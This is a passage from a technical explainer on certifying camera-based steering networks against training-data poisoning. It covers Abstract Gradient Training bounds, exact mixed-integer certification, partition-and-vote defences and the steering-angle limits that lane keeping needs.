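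Sosnin and colleagues distinguish sound proof methods, which never certify a limit that an attack could break, from complete ones, which also certify every limit that holds. Most practical methods are sound but incomplete, so a failure to certify a network doesn't show that a harmful attack exists.

### An interval for every weight

Nobody can train a network on every dataset an attacker might produce. Abstract Gradient Training (AGT), which Sosnin and colleagues describe in their November 2025 paper, instead runs alongside ordinary training and tracks the lowest and highest values that poisoning could have given each weight so far.

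1. Both numbers start at the weight's initial value, because no poisoned frame has affected it yet.
2. For each frame in the batch, AGT passes the image through the network with intervals in place of weights. This gives a lowest and a highest possible angle, ŷ_L and ŷ_U.
3. AGT then bounds each frame's gradient, the quantity that tells training how to change a weight. For squared error, the gradient at the output is 2(ŷ − y). If the attacker can move the label by up to ν, it lies between 2(ŷ_L − y − ν) and 2(ŷ_U − y + ν). Backpropagation carries this interval back to every weight.
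4. For each weight, AGT works out how much poisoning could raise each frame's gradient and assumes that the attacker picks the n frames with the largest increases. With b frames in the batch, the highest average gradient is

   G_U = (1/b) [ Σ gᵢ + the n largest values of (g̃ᵢ − gᵢ) ]

   where gᵢ is the upper bound for frame i with its own data clean and g̃ᵢ is the upper bound with its data poisoned. The lowest average, G_L, follows in the same way.
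5. The update combines the extremes, with η as the learning rate:

   w_L ← w_L − η G_U and w_U ← w_U − η G_L

After the last update, these intervals contain the weights of every network the attacker could have produced. Passing any image through the network with these intervals gives a lowest and highest predicted angle.

If an attacker can replace whole frames, a single replaced frame can have an arbitrarily large gradient. AGT can then bound the damage only if the developer clips every gradient to a fixed range during training, which can make the network less accurate.

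### One weight and four labels

A model with a single weight, f = wx, shows how the intervals grow. It trains on one batch of four frames, each with x = 1 and a label y = 0.2. The weight starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.5. The loss is half the squared error, so each frame's gradient is w − y. The attacker can change one label by up to 0.1.

In the first step, clean training moves w from 0 to 0.1. The attacker can change the average gradient by up to 0.1/4 = 0.025, and so the weight by up to 0.5 × 0.025 = 0.0125. The interval runs from 0.0875 to 0.1125, and its half-width is exactly the most the attacker can shift the weight.

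In the second step, clean training moves w to 0.15. The false label again changes the average gradient by up to 0.025, and the uncertainty in w adds another 0.0125. The new half-width is therefore

0.0125 + 0.5 × (0.025 + 0.0125) = 0.03125

The attacker can't do this much damage. If the false label is 0.1, the average label is 0.175. The first step gives w = 0.0875, and the second gives 0.0875 + 0.5 × (0.175 − 0.0875) = 0.13125, which is only 0.01875 below the clean value.

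The bound is too wide because AGT pairs the lowest weight with the highest gradient. These can't occur together, since the gradient is w − y and a low weight therefore has a low gradient. Training pulls such a weight back up. At each step, real training halves the earlier damage and then adds 0.0125, while AGT multiplies the earlier damage by 1.5 before adding the same amount.

| Updates | AGT half-width | True worst case |
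|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| 2 | 0.03125 | 0.01875 |
| 3 | 0.059 | 0.022 |
| 5 | 0.165 | 0.024 |
| 10 | 1.417 | 0.025 |

The true damage levels off at 0.025, which matches the averaging formula pΔ when an attacker moves a quarter of the labels by 0.1. After ten updates, AGT's limit is more than 50 times the true damage, which is too high to be useful for a label of 0.2.

For a real network, the bounds are loose for other reasons too. AGT chooses the worst n frames separately for each weight, although an attacker has to choose one set of frames for all of them. It also allows n poisoned frames in every batch, even when the attacker has only n in the whole dataset. The group's earlier paper, *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, reports that such bounds tend to weaken exponentially with depth, and that useful guarantees often require larger batches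 or fewer passes over the data than usual. A larger batch helps because it dilutes the n poisoned frames. With eight frames in the batch instead of four, every number in the table would halve.

Researchers can still prove useful limits for simple models. Sosnin and colleagues obtained a meaningful limit for a network with one hidden layer that predicted household electricity use, even when the attacker could slightly alter every sample.

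### Exact bounds and their price

Mixed-integer programming can remove most of this looseness. It expresses the whole training run as equations and yes-or-no choices, such as whether the attacker alters frame 17, and a solver then searches for the true worst case.

Sosnin and colleagues compared interval arithmetic with an exact method on a classifier with ten weights, 128 training samples and 14 updates, where the attacker could flip one label. Interval arithmetic took 2.2 seconds and gave intervals with a total width of 339.7. The exact method cut the width to 15.3 but took 54 minutes. The team also trained the classifier with every possible flip and found that both ends of every exact interval matched a real attack. The bounds on the predictions were still slightly loose, because the final intervals treat the weights as independent.

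*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) aims to close such gaps. It presents what it calls the first general framework for certificates that are both sound and complete under standard, unmodified training. With such a certificate, a developer could tell whether a limit actually fails or the proof is just loose. Computing time is still a serious obstacle for steering, since NVIDIA's original network has about 25,000 times as many weights as the ten-weight classifier.

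In one special case, an exact answer is easy. Suppose a developer freezes all of a steering network except its last layer, and the attacker can change only labels. With squared error and a fixed order of frames, the final prediction for an image is then a constant plus a weighted sum of the training labels:

f(x) = c + Σ aᵢ yᵢ

The worst attack moves the n labels with the largest influence, so the greatest possible shift is ν times the sum of the n largest |aᵢ|. In the one-weight example, each aᵢ is 0.1875 after two updates, so the formula gives 0.1 × 0.1875 = 0.01875, which matches the true value. This approach makes the network less adaptable, because in a DAVE-2 design, training on the new recordings could change only ten weights and a constant.

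### The steering experiment

Sosnin and colleagues tested AGT on a version of PilotNet. They first trained the model normally on videos 2 to 6 of the Udacity recordings, then fine-tuned only its dense (fully connected) layers on video 1, which has difficult lighting. They assumed that an attacker might have altered some of video 1's labels.

In *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, each batch held 10,000 frames, 70% from the earlier, trusted recordings and 30% from the new one. A budget of n = 300 is therefore 3% of a batch but 10% of its new frames. AGT added little computing time, taking 53 seconds per update compared with 42 for ordinary training.

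Training lasted only two passes over the data, which would be about eight updates even if each pass covered all 31,573 frames in the dataset. With batches of 32, a single pass would take nearly 1,000 updates. The one-weight example suggests why the team kept the run so short.

Fine-tuning improved the network's predictions on video 1. The certified upper limit on its mean squared error rose with the number of labels the attacker could alter, and how fast it rose depended strongly on ν, the largest change allowed to each label. The paper plots these limits as curves without giving numerical values. It also shows the range of possible steering angles on sample images for n = 300 and ν = 0.01.

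That setting covers only a very weak attack. If the labels are in radians, the limit of 0.01 is about 0.04° at the example car's road wheels. By the averaging formula, moving a tenth of the new labels that far would shift the steering by only 0.004°. To cause a 0.5° bias with a tenth of the labels, an attacker would have to move each one by 5°, about 130 times the limit.

The experiment is still a real advance, because it proves something about a camera-based steering network without replacing the way engineers train it. Its guarantee leaves several things uncovered:

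- The pretraining data: false labels in videos 2 to 6 could already have affected the starting weights, and the proof also assumes that the 70% of older frames in each batch are clean.
- Poisoned images: the attacker in this test can change only labels, so the result doesn't cover someone who pastes a trigger into the frames. AGT can include small image changes, but they loosen the bounds more than label changes of the same size, because they affect both the prediction and the gradient calculation.
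- The car's path: the bounds apply to single recorded images, and no car or simulator followed the predicted angles.

The certificate also belongs to one training run. A developer who shuffles the frames differently or changes the learning rate needs a new one.

### Training many networks and taking a vote

Another way to limit poisoning is to keep each bad frame away from most of the system. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into separate parts, trains one classifier on each and combines their votes. Each sample is assigned to a part by a hash function, a fixed rule that turns the sample into a number. Adding or deleting one sample therefore affects only one classifier. If 80 of 101 classifiers vote for one class and 21 for another, the attacker must corrupt at least 30 of the 80 to change the result.

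This proof doesn't depend on how each classifier is trained, so it avoids AGT's growing intervals. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted samples. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the number was only nine. A likely reason is that photographs are harder to classify, so each network needs more data and the developer can't divide the dataset into as many parts.

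Sosnin and colleagues compared the two methods on MNIST with flipped labels. The partition method used 3,000 networks and about 20 hours of computing, while AGT finished in seconds. But the partition method gave stronger guarantees in every setting they tested.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) gives a theoretical reason for this strength. If its conjecture is true and each network learns from its data as efficiently as possible, partitioning comes within a constant factor of the best possible robustness.

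### From votes to steering angles

Majority voting doesn't work for steering networks, because 101 networks will probably give 101 different angles. Hammoudeh and Lowd take the median instead. The mean offers no protection, since one corrupted network with an extreme output can move it as far as the attacker likes. To push the median over a limit, the attacker has to push at least half of the outputs over it.

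For an odd number of networks T, of which N stay on the safe side of a limit, the attacker can corrupt

R = N − (T + 1)/2

networks without moving the median past it. Suppose the safe range for an image is 1.5° to 2.5°. Of 101 networks, 95 give an angle below 2.5° and 90 give one above 1.5°. The upper limit survives 95 − 51 = 44 corrupted networks and the lower one 90 − 51 = 39, so the guarantee is 39. The median angle stays in range after any 39 insertions or deletions. Replacing a frame can count as two changes, because the new frame may go to a different network.

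This calculation assumes that one changed frame can make a network output anything. Hammoudeh and Lowd show that this assumption is often too pessimistic, and they count how many changes each network can withstand. If every network in the example needed at least three changed frames to cross the limit, the guarantee would rise from 39 changes to 119.

In experiments, up to 50% of test predictions had guaranteed accuracy when an attacker could corrupt 1% of the training data, and up to 30% did at 4% corruption. These are the best results across several datasets, none of which involved steering. The other predictions have no such guarantee, though they aren't necessarily vulnerable. In a car, the frames without a guarantee would probably cluster in sharp bends or poor light, where the networks disagree most, and an attacker needs a run of such frames.

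For steering, data is a tighter constraint than computing power. The original PilotNet is small, so 101 copies would have only about 25 million weights in total. But splitting Udacity's 33,608 centre-camera frames among them would leave each with about 333 frames, or 17 seconds of driving. A large fleet could give each network hundreds of hours.

A fleet developer should also assign whole cars or data suppliers, rather than single frames, to each part. If the hash assigns frames individually, one poisoned clip of 250 frames can reach nearly all 101 networks. If all of a car's recordings go to the same network, an attacker must compromise at least 39 cars to corrupt 39 networks. The developer needs the signed records of origin discussed earlier to know where each recording came from.

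### Whether voting covers backdoors

Published papers disagree about whether partition certificates protect against triggers. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* claims that they can't. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) counts backdoor attacks as covered, assuming the trigger wouldn't work against networks trained on clean data.

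The disagreement is mostly about what the certificate has to cover. For any image, with or without a trigger, the vote count limits how far poisoning can have changed the output. It doesn't limit the trigger's effect on a network trained on clean data. Assuming that this effect is small is probably reasonable for an ordinary traffic cone, but not for patterns like the ones in *DeepBillboard*, which misled networks trained on clean data.

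A certificate for the current test images does not cover a trigger the developer has never seen. AGT can cover a set of possible triggers in advance by adding an interval for every pixel the attacker might change, but this widens the bounds. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) is one example of ongoing research on this problem.

### How small a bound in degrees must be

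A certified limit on mean squared error is hard to relate to how the car drives, because the error is averaged over many frames. A rise of 0.017 could mean a steady error of 0.5° at the road wheels, or an error of 5° on one frame in a hundred and none on the others. If all the frames with the 5° error fell in one bend, the car would leave its lane. A useful certificate would therefore limit the error in the angle for each image.

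The limit would be impossibly strict if the proof ignored the network's ability to correct the car's course. In the bicycle-model example, an uncorrected error of 0.5° took the car out of its lane in under a second at 25 m/s. The error would have to stay below about 0.004° for that car to remain in its lane for ten seconds without correction.

Now suppose the certificate shows that poisoning can move the angle by at most β from the clean network's output, for every image the camera might record, including those with a trigger in view. The poisoned network then still makes the clean network's corrections, to within β. As calculated earlier, the example car with both corrections crosses the lane line once a constant added error exceeds about 1° at the road wheels. Because its corrections don't overshoot, an error that varies from frame to frame can't push the car further than a constant error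 of the same maximum size.

For this car, β must therefore stay below about 1°, or 0.25 in Udacity's units if they are radians. This limit assumes that the clean network doesn't drift by itself. If it sometimes drifts 0.4 m, the limit falls to about 0.5°, or 0.13 in the same units. A car with weaker corrections, a longer delay or a narrower lane would need a tighter limit.

Such a limit matters only if it holds for a realistic poisoning budget. For the label attacks considered earlier, that would mean 5% of labels moved by 10° or 25% moved by 2°, rather than 10% of the new labels moved by 0.04°.

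The proof must also hold for images from a car that is off-centre or pointing the wrong way, which recordings of competent drivers rarely contain. A developer could collect those images in a closed-loop simulator and calculate the bound for each one. The car could also calculate the bound while driving. With AGT, this would take roughly four times the computation of an ordinary prediction. With a median of many networks, it requires only a count of their outputs. The car would need a safe response whenever the bound became too wide, such as slowing down early enough for an independent lane check to act.
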